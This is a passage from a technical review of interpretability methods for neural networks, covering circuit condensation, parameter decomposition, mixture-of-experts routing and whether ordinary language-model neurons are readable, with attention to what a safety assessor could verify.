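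Some circuits became small enough to test every subset of their connections. A circuit with 13 connections has 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets, compared with 2⁴⁰⁰ for a circuit with 400. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of 19 small circuits and found that 11 needed all their connections. In the most redundant of the others, three of the 12 connections were enough. But every circuit checked for interactions contained connections whose combined effect differed from the sum of their separate effects, so a reviewer could not safely approve connections one at a time.

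For the task with John and Mary, the condensed GPT-2 circuit had 24 attention heads, including 17 of the 26 in the published circuit. The existing method returned 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. The condensed circuit is easier to inspect but leaves out more of the known mechanism, including three of the eight backup heads, which mainly take over when the usual heads fail. An assessor would want to know about such backups because they affect what a system does after a fault.

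The circuit also describes the adapted model, not the original. The two models typically chose the same answer on 96.5% of test examples. Where Senthil Kumar could test it, the condensed circuit usually predicted the original model's errors better than an ordinary circuit of the same size did. A developer could avoid the mismatch by deploying the adapted model, but would then have to validate it again. The adapted model's perplexity on a separate set of text was typically 9% higher than the original's, despite the 5% limit during training.

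Retraining the model for the John and Mary task made that task about 16 times easier to localise, but circuits for unrelated tasks stayed the same size. The method therefore suits a short list of critical functions better than a general review of a network.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition tries to split a trained model's weights into separate mechanisms without changing the model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more practical version of an earlier method that needed careful tuning and too much computation, but the new version was still limited to small models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the latest version to a complete small language model.

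The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each piece takes a weighted sum of its inputs, using the numbers in v as the weights, and adds a fixed pattern u, scaled by that sum, to the output. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it separate mechanisms that overlap.

A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a number m between g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays at full strength and one with g = 0 can have any strength from off to fully on. The model's output should stay almost the same for every allowed combination of m values. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses some random ones and some chosen by an adversary, as in the test that Bushnaq proposed for circuits.

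Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- the change in output under random settings
- the change in output under the adversary's settings
- the total importance of the pieces
- an extra penalty for pieces that matter on many tokens
- the part of each matrix that the pieces fail to reproduce

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they trained themselves. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 of them (2.1%) mattered for any one token. Many responded to recognisable things, such as the word "it" or conjunctions like "and" and "but".

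The attention results raise a problem for methods that treat heads as the basic units, because a circuit diagram made of heads would show one mechanism as several. In the second of the four attention layers, one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights together direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing the interaction between these two pieces disrupts the behaviour in all of those heads.

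Also encouragingly, when the researchers allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders learned more features whenever they had room for more. The pieces therefore depend less than transcoder features do on a setting that the researcher has to choose.

The decomposition is far from exact. The original model's loss was 2.71, but with only the important pieces switched on it was 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The adversary also breaks the decomposition if it searches for long enough. The researchers measure the change in output with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, but 25 after 160. They argue that complete resistance would not necessarily be desirable,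 but an assessor would have to decide how much is enough.

The evidence so far does not fully support the researchers' claim, in an online post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that the approach is more or less ready for use at scale on models people care about. In single-matrix experiments on GPT-2, the sparse weight decomposition researchers could not get the method's original objective to match the model closely enough to compare circuits fairly. A commenter in the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also acknowledges that the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token.

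### Coupling a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues try to explain an already trained dense model by training a sparse model alongside it. They connect the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back. In effect, each bridge is a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations.

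Besides the usual prediction error, training penalises errors in translation. It also runs hybrids of the two models, which start in one and switch to the other partway through, and penalises any difference between their output and the dense model's. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP blocks, which would allow 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, but Gao and colleagues train only on those that switch once.

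They tested the bridges by changing one activation in the sparse model, translating the change and adding it to the dense model. In the first test, the code contained a double-quoted string, and they set the sparse model's quote-type activation to its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the second test, the code ended with "return True", which a new line should follow. They changed an activation that tracks whether a line should end in a colon, as "while True" does. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

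These tests show that the dense model contains information corresponding to particular nodes in the sparse one, and that changing this information affects the output. They do not show that the dense model processes the information through the same circuit. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and both tests used the same small dense model. Bridges make it possible to keep the dense model, but they still require the compute to train a sparse one.

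### What could reconcile the findings

The studies that report smaller circuits count different things as connections, and the reductions are usually much larger in connections than in units.

| Method | What counts as a connection | Reduction in connections | Reduction in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning (Zhang) | One weight | About 3 times at 70%, 9 times at 90% | None |
| Sparse attention (Draye and colleagues) | A link between attention heads or MLP blocks | Up to 100 times | Up to 4 times fewer heads |
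| Condensation (Senthil Kumar) | A link between attention heads or MLP blocks | 8 times on average | From 61 heads to 24 in one task |

Much, but not all, of the difference in size between these results comes from what each study counted. Retrained language models also had fewer units in their circuits, whereas Zhang's pruned networks did not.

The timing of sparsification may explain more. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, while pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Neither pruning method in IMPACT uses information about which class a weight serves, so nothing encourages the classes to separate. Senthil Kumar's comparison supports the timing explanation, since the same search found much larger circuits when the weights were frozen and the model could not adapt.

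But a network does not have to be sparse from the start, since Draye and colleagues and Senthil Kumar both began with trained dense models. Retraining alone is not enough either, because Zhang's pruned networks also had further training and their circuits still grew. After each cut, Frankle and Bau reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training so the network could learn a new solution. They saw no gain in single units, though they did not measure circuits. Success may depend on whether training itself rewards the model for using fewer connections. Ordinary fine-tuning after pruning only recovers accuracy with the remaining connections.

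Sparse weight decomposition fits this account less well, because it produced smaller circuits from a single matrix without retraining the model. Zhang attributes this to factorisation creating new units, whereas pruning keeps the original ones. Choosing better units can apparently reveal some simplicity already present in the trained model.

The difference between images and language is harder to judge. Image networks can also have smaller circuits, as the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Golechha and colleagues trained to form clusters had circuits with fewer parameters than those in ordinary classifiers. Choosing between "John" and "Mary" in a fixed sentence is also a much easier task than telling alligators from everything else in a photograph, so its circuit might be smaller in any network.

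Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. If its circuits had fewer nodes at the same fidelity, the difference would more likely be due to when sparsity was introduced. If they did not, it would more likely be due to the images or the task.

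## Architectures that use few neurons or experts at a time

Graphics processors handle scattered zero weights inefficiently, but they can skip work when whole blocks of neurons are inactive. Many large language models therefore use a mixture-of-experts design, though their makers chose it for speed rather than transparency.

Designers can build activation sparsity into a network with an activation function that lets strong neurons suppress weak ones, or with a top-k rule that keeps only the k largest activations. Korznikov and colleagues used a top-k rule in their small story model. On a larger scale, a router chooses a few blocks of neurons for each token and skips the rest.

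### Strong neurons that suppress weak ones

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLP blocks with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of totals for all the neurons in a block. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger totals. Four neurons with totals (4, 1, 4, 1) get activations of about (2, 0, 2, 0). One strong neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps nearly all its strength, but a signal spread evenly as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This creates an incentive during training to represent a concept with one strong neuron instead of many weak ones.

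By itself, the function made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the function removed this penalty. Raters from the research team looked at text that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 60% of neurons in models with the function and 35% in ordinary models. In the largest models, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the rates were 42% and 33%.

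Unfortunately, the LayerNorm may have restored performance by letting superposition back in. Suppose a concept is a weak pattern over two of four neurons, (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU shrinks it to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). LayerNorm then rescales it to (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result as for a pattern four times as strong. The raters looked at activations before this step, where the pattern seems negligible, but later layers receive it at full strength. Elhage and colleagues found theoretical and experimental signs that some concepts were hidden this way.

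They later lost confidence in the ratings too, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active. For an assessor, this means that a clear label based on a neuron's strongest activations may cover only part of what the neuron does.

### How a router chooses experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, several smaller MLP blocks, the experts, take the place of one large block. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, write the standard router as

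w = softmax(TopK(Wx))

where x is the token's list of numbers and W is a learned matrix with one row per expert. Wx gives each expert a score, TopK keeps the k highest, and softmax turns those into weights. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

Suppose a token has these scores and k is 2:

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
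| Score | 0.5 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| Weight | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 0.73 times expert 3's output plus 0.27 times expert 6's. Expert 8 contributes nothing, although its score is only 0.1 below expert 6's, so a tiny change in the input could make the router pick it instead. Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 3 in one layer is unrelated to expert 3 in the next.

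Nobody assigns these experts a subject, as a designer does in gradient routing. Training does push them towards equal use, because otherwise a few experts that improve early get chosen more and more while the rest learn little. A common penalty, which Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) use in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, is

αN Σ fₑPₑ

where N is the number of experts, fₑ is the share of inputs sent to expert e, Pₑ is the router's average probability for that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With eight experts, NΣfₑPₑ is 1 if use is perfectly even and 8 if one expert gets everything. Human subjects are not equally common, however. If half the training text is code, even use forces several experts to share it, while an expert on a rare subject has to take on other work as well.

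### Less overlap between concepts

Experts could still make a network easier to read by reducing superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by extending the toy models that compress many features into a few dimensions to mixtures of experts. A dense model compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, while the mixture-of-experts models divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

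Models with more experts stored fewer features per dimension, so their features overlapped less. Features in different experts could not interfere with each other. The dense model always reconstructed its inputs more accurately because superposition let it store more features, but this advantage shrank as the number of experts grew.

In theory, enough experts could remove the overlap completely. If at most *a* of *n* features occur together, a model could have a separate expert for every combination of *a* features. This takes 190 experts for 20 features with at most two at a time, but about 75 million for 100 features with at most five at a time, so a practical model would need experts that each cover many combinations.

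Another experiment tested how well the choice of expert reveals what is in the input. Across 100 models with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no feature without overlap, and 387 stored exactly one without overlap. The router chose each of these 387 experts for about 10% of all inputs, 18% of inputs that contained the expert's own feature, and 67% of inputs that contained only that feature. The 18% figure is more relevant because realistic inputs contain many features at once, and it means the router usually sent inputs with the feature to a different expert.

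These models only reconstruct artificial inputs. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean that features do not overlap, which does not guarantee that each has its own neuron.

### Monet's 262,144 experts

*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that experts in image models become more specialised as their number increases. With 32 experts, one expert processed alligators, limousines and a quilt, while with 1,024, many experts mattered for only one class. If this pattern holds generally, a designer could make experts more specialised by using a great many of them.

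Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, used far more experts, with 262,144 in every layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so one version of the model builds each expert by combining one of 512 first parts with one of 512 second parts, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. Each expert therefore shares a part with 1,022 others. An engineer can switch off a single expert, but retraining it would also change those that share its parts.

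Monet performs slightly worse than an ordinary model trained on the same text. The better of two 4.1-billion-parameter versions averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model with 3.8 billion parameters.

Park and colleagues tested whether experts hold separate knowledge by removing those that the router favoured for one subject. They counted an expert as specialised if its routing probability for a subject was at least twice that for any other. In a model trained on code, removing the Python experts cut the share of Python problems solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, and the average for five other languages by 1.1. Removing the JavaScript experts cut the share for JavaScript by 9.1 points and the average for the other languages by 1.4.

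The results for academic subjects were weaker. Removing a subject's experts reduced accuracy on that subject by 0.4 to 5.5 points, or about 2.7 on average. Accuracy had little room to fall, since the model scored only about 35% on a test where guessing among four options would score 25%. But removing the law experts reduced accuracy in law by only 0.8 points, so most of the model's information about law must have been stored outside those experts.

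Removing experts associated with toxic text also had a limited effect. Removing 4.1% of experts lowered the probability of toxic output after toxic prompts from 93% to 77%, with no loss on the benchmarks. Removing 14.4% lowered it to 56%, with a small loss on the benchmarks.

The labels given to experts also need checking. Park and colleagues describe one expert as specialising in chemical compounds, and its top examples do include SO₂ and CCl₄. But they also include formulations named F1 and F2 and the thyroid hormones T3 and T4, so the expert may partly respond to a letter followed by a number.

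### Choosing the experts with the fewest active neurons

Yang and colleagues kept just eight experts in their model, MoE-X, and made the neuron activations inside them sparse. They used ReLU, which sets many activations to exactly zero, and designed a router that favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

Computing every expert's activations just to count them would defeat the purpose of a router. Instead, it estimates the count as

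D × Φ(μ/σ)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert, and μ and σ are the estimated mean and spread of their totals for this token. Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. An expert with 2,048 neurons and μ/σ = −1 should have about 325 active, while one with −1.5 should have about 137, so the router prefers the second.

The researchers tested readability on models trained to predict moves in written records of chess games, because the true board position is always known. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, such as a particular piece on a particular square. Reconstruction measures how well the whole board can be recovered from the neurons. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

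| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense model | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU and Monet, both designed for readability, scored below the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues suggest that Monet's experts cannot work independently because their routing scores depend on one another. The test may also favor some designs over others, because it looks for single neurons that track chess pieces, which are only one kind of readable structure.

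Most of MoE-X's advantage over an ordinary mixture of experts came from ReLU, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. Reconstruction was already 0.829 with ReLU and a standard router. But ReLU made the dense model slightly worse, so sparse activations may help only when there are enough neurons. The mixture-of-experts models had four times as many neurons in total as the dense ones, because the comparison matched only the parameters active at one time.

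MoE-X also works as a language model. On one set of web text, the small version had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for an ordinary mixture of experts and 22.8 for GPT-2, which used fewer active parameters. Passing GPT-2's activations through a sparse autoencoder raised its perplexity to 31.6. A language model could describe MoE-X's neurons about as accurately as it could the autoencoder's features, so MoE-X was about as easy to interpret without that increase in perplexity.

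### Experts with a single neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduces each expert to one neuron and removes its activation function. The layer's output is

Σ gᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ

where the sum runs over the chosen neurons, vᵢ holds neuron i's input weights, uᵢ is its output vector and gᵢ is the router's score for it. The full layer runs several such groups in parallel, with eight neurons chosen in each. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the layer's parameters are active for any token.

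The router gives each neuron a row and a column so that it does not have to score every neuron separately. For a million neurons in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, it computes 1,000 row scores and 1,000 column scores, and each neuron's score is the sum of its row score and column score.

After the router makes its selections, the rest of the layer is linear, so an engineer can calculate exactly how a change in the input would affect the output, as long as the router's selections and scores stay the same. The activation functions in an ordinary MLP block complicate this calculation.

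Linear neurons also performed better. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 18.2 without an activation function and between 20.6 and 21.1 with one. In models with up to four billion parameters, the design was competitive with dense models and other mixtures of experts that used the same amount of computation, though training times on current chips may differ.

Schug tested readability only on a four-layer model trained on children's stories. The router's scores identify the small linear circuit that processes a token, so tokens with similar scores go through similar circuits. The circuit for "dog" was close to those for other animals, and the circuit for the name "Max" was close to those for other names. Even the nearest circuits to the one for "wore" were far away, and their tokens had no obvious connection with the word.

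In a causal test, the model completed prompts such as "The turtle was", where the usual answer is "slow". Schug replaced the router's scores with those from a prompt about a different noun and measured

(preference after the swap − original preference) / (other prompt's preference − original preference)

Preference here means how strongly the model favours "slow" over the other noun's adjective. The result is 0 if the swap does nothing and 1 if the model behaves as if given the other prompt. The effects were moderate, so the circuits hold some of this knowledge but probably not all of it. The effects were larger when Schug swapped the scores at the noun than at "was", which suggests the model retrieves the fact as soon as it reaches the noun.

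### What a routing record reveals

A record of which experts handled each token takes very little storage. With two of eight experts active, each layer has 28 possible pairs, so five bits are enough to identify the pair used. An eight-layer model like those in the chess tests needs five bytes per token. Storing the activations of the chosen experts' 4,096 neurons in every layer would take about 65,000 bytes per token, at two bytes per activation. An investigator who reruns a system after an accident could use the record to check that the same experts handled the input both times, since a small difference in rounding could change which of two experts with nearly equal scores is chosen.

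Interpreting the record is much harder. Park and colleagues applied their twofold rule to OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, and found no expert that specialised in any of 14 academic subjects. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found weaker specialisation, in which experts served several domains but the router sent groups of them a larger share of the traffic from their own domain than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points. An expert can be used clearly more for one subject without meeting the twofold rule.

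Subject may be the wrong way to categorise experts. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. A plot of experts against subjects could make that expert look specialised in mathematics, only because mathematical writing uses a lot of LaTeX. The paper also found more selective neurons in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones.

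*RouterInterp* proposes that each expert covers a collection of unrelated narrow features. The method predicts the router's choices from sparse autoencoder features and uses the best predictors to describe each expert. If the proposal is right, an investigator who knows that expert 3 handled a token still has several possible reasons why the router chose it.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to label all 128 experts in one layer, then grouped the labels into 11 domains. There were 28 experts for computing and 20 for mathematics and reasoning, probably because the training data contained so much of both. Another 36 handled the form of text, particular languages, or names and identifiers, which a person dividing the work by subject would probably not have thought of. But a short label can leave out an expert's less common uses, so these results don't rule out the mixed experts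 that *RouterInterp* describes.

These studies use different criteria for specialisation, which makes their disagreements hard to settle. In *Conditional computation in neural networks*, Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024) consider plots of routing decisions almost always informative, but point out that the field lacks principled benchmarks for analysing them. They also cite evidence that many routing decisions ignore context and become fixed early in training. In those cases, the routing decisions may show little more than which words were in the input.

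A developer who wants to use routing records in a safety case would therefore have to validate the experts' labels on the system itself. If an expert is labeled as handling dosage instructions, the router should send it new dosage instructions and rarely anything else. Blocking that expert should also damage the model's handling of dosages much more than blocking another expert that is used equally often.

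## Are the neurons of ordinary language models already sparse and readable?

Researchers train sparse models and add second networks largely because they consider the neurons of an ordinary dense model unreadable. In 2026, several groups re-examined those neurons with better tools and found them much easier to understand than earlier work had suggested. If they are right, a manufacturer could keep an ordinary network that an assessor could still examine neuron by neuron.

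The debate covers three claims that are easy to confuse: only a few neurons matter for a given output, a person can name the role of each, and these roles together explain what the model does. Even if only 200 neurons determine an answer, someone might be unable to say what any of them does, or might describe each one well and still be unable to work out the answer from the descriptions.

### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

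The first large attempts to label neurons in language models had little success. In 2023, an OpenAI project that used a language model to explain neurons automatically found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) by Cammarata, who started the project.

In the same year, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small language model with one attention layer and one MLP block of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the block's activations. One of them then rated the interpretability of neurons and features out of 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where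 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

Bricken and colleagues showed the rater examples from the whole range of each unit's activations because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if a person looks only at the examples that activate them most. Much of the later disagreement is about whether the weaker activations matter.

They also argued that sparse activations could not solve the problem by themselves. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its training text contains four equally common patterns, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on for only one pattern, the model predicts that pattern's next word correctly but has to guess among three words for the others. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two patterns, the model always has to guess between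 two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even though there are no other neurons for it to overlap with.

This example also shows why the online post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the two ideas. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible cause of it. Sparse activations can still be useful despite this argument, since Korznikov and colleagues later got much more readable neurons by allowing only eight per block to contribute.

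Sparse autoencoders became the standard alternative, but inserting one into a model makes its predictions worse. The autoencoder with 4,096 features kept 79% of the improvement that the MLP block makes to the model's predictions. Such scores can be misleadingly high. If a model's loss is 2 and rises to 7 without some component, an autoencoder that prevents 90% of the rise still leaves the loss at 2.5. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting just one of the best autoencoders then available usually made a language model predict only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation.

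The features also depend on how many the researcher chooses to train. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, when they trained an autoencoder with 512 features. With 4,096 features they found three, and with 16,384 they found many more. Neurons have neither problem, because their activations are exact and the architecture fixes how many there are.

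### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier circuit studies underrated neurons by comparing autoencoder features with the entries of an MLP block's output, which is what the block adds to the residual stream. Each entry combines contributions from thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations, before the block combines them.

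In Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. The researchers suggest this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons. Nothing similar applies to output entries.

The test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder examples put another noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers scored each neuron by

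(v − v′) × (effect on m of a small change in v)

where v is the neuron's activation, v′ is its activation when the subject or another noun changes between singular and plural, and m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb. They calculated the second factor on a simplified copy of the model. The copy holds some quantities, such as the attention shares and the divisor in RMSNorm (Llama's variant of LayerNorm), at their values for that sentence. A more common method needed ten passes backwards through the network instead of one and gave larger circuits.

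They then kept the neurons with the highest scores, set the others to their average activations and tested the original model. The measure of faithfulness was

(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_circuit is the preference with only the circuit intact, m_full is the full model's preference, and m_none is the preference with every neuron at its average. Suppose these are 3.8, 4 and 0. The faithfulness is then 0.95. A second test removes the circuit and keeps everything else, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second. About 200 neurons came close to both scores, in a model with nearly 460,000. Circuits of autoencoder features needed about as many units.

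Arora and colleagues rank neurons individually instead of training a mask to find combinations that work, so their method is less likely to build a circuit from unrelated parts. It still ablates everything outside the circuit at once, which can make a small circuit look better than it is. Even so, the result is good evidence that few MLP neurons matter for a narrow grammatical choice.

The connections between these neurons are much less sparse. A circuit built from a starting set of 1,000 neurons needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness, while the circuit for closing strings in the weight-sparse model from Gao and colleagues has only nine connections. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because a connection here is one neuron's effect on another through the residual stream and attention layers, not a single weight. Even so, ordinary models seem to give an assessor a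 fairly short list of neurons but too many connections to read.

Many of those connections may be weak enough to ignore, as Knittel and Pfister's results suggest, but an assessor would need evidence of that.

### Was superposition the wrong explanation?

Cammarata, who worked on the original InceptionV1 circuits and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader argument in an essay framed as a working hypothesis, and disputes the evidence that first led many researchers to accept superposition.

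The best-known example was the car detector whose signal spreads into neurons for dogs. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues interpreted this as a way to store "car" compactly, so that later layers could recover it from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features that help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. This suggests that poor design caused much of the difficulty in interpreting the original neurons.

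Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely readable. In smaller networks, neurons covered broader categories, so one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron, the smallest networks should have done so the most. This is evidence against superposition in these networks, although it depends on someone's judgement of what counts as a single category.

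Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization". As training continues, a neuron starts to respond to things related to what it already detects. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these patterns were unrelated. Knowing its history makes the combination easier to understand, but an assessor would still have to allow for all three patterns.

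*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a less favourable result for AlexNet, an older image network. Explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This fits Cammarata's view that older designs produce messier neurons, but it also means nobody can assume a particular network is readable without checking.

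Readable neurons would not disprove superposition either, because a network could use single neurons for common concepts and spread rarer ones weakly across many neurons. The experiments by Elhage and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues show that small networks can store concepts this way, but it is unclear how much large language models do.

### How many neurons a model needs

Arora and colleagues tested single tasks. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a model needs for text in general. The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters.

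For each token, the experts that the router chooses in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations, positive or negative, and zeroed the other 92.2%. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

The 2.9% rise is an average, which can hide large errors on a few inputs, so a safety case would need to show which predictions changed. The rise may also represent more lost ability than it seems to. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about 8% returned the loss to its level 12% of the way through training, though the two models are too different to convert one figure into the other.

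The percentage also leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons active for every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% to keep the loss within the same limit.

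Their main study tested 23 open models, 17 dense and six with a mixture of experts, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they found how many neurons it had to keep per token to prevent the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

| Family of dense models | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
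|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold, to 286,000. A person who spent ten seconds on each would take about 800 hours to check a single token.

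This does not necessarily contradict the finding that 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement, because the two experiments use different tasks and treat the other neurons differently. In the agreement test, the model only has to choose between two forms of a verb in sentences with a fixed pattern, and the other neurons stay at their average activations, which can preserve information common to those sentences. In the 23-model study, the neurons that are kept have to reproduce the model's predictions on varied text while the others are set to zero.

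There is therefore good evidence that few neurons matter for narrow choices. For a whole prediction in a large model, the neurons that matter are few only as a percentage of the total. An assessor reviewing a specific function might have a manageable number of neurons to examine, but a general review would need extensive automation.

### Naming what each neuron does

Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output across many pieces of text, then group similar patterns of connection into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron that mainly responds to Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

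Automated research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model predicted a neuron's activation on each token from its description. When the researchers substituted the predictions for the real activations, they recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, out of the damage that it was possible to recover. This test covered strong activations.
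- A model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

The last result is especially persuasive because a vague or wrong description would be unlikely to lead to such text. But it shows only that the description covers one way to activate the neuron, and there may be others it leaves out.

The 95% figure is easier to achieve than it sounds. Random passages rarely involve Colorado, so a rough description would often be enough. Telling passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be harder. The accuracy also means less for a neuron that is rarely active. If one passage in 1,000 strongly activates the neuron, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that do and 5% of those that don't, it will raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

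Cammarata's estimate covers more of a network but is much less precise. It counts "neuron poles", where a pole is one sign (positive or negative) of a neuron's activation. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related uses. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

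These figures can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023 because the models, tools and standards have all changed. Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends on how much weak activations count and what is treated as a single concept. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and people might disagree about whether these are related uses or evidence that the neuron is polysemantic.

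#### Do weak activations matter?

Bricken and colleagues gave low scores partly because they included weak activations. Tigges and colleagues respond that a neuron has most of its effect when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Removing the weaker activations does little harm to the model, and descriptions work better for the stronger ones. On this view, the early raters gave too much weight to activations that barely affect the model.

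This answer is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the model usually behaves, but many weak contributions might still add up to a large one on an unusual input. Weak activations with other meanings also made Elhage and colleagues doubt their ratings of SoLU models. An assessor would want evidence that weak activations remain unimportant in the conditions that matter for safety.

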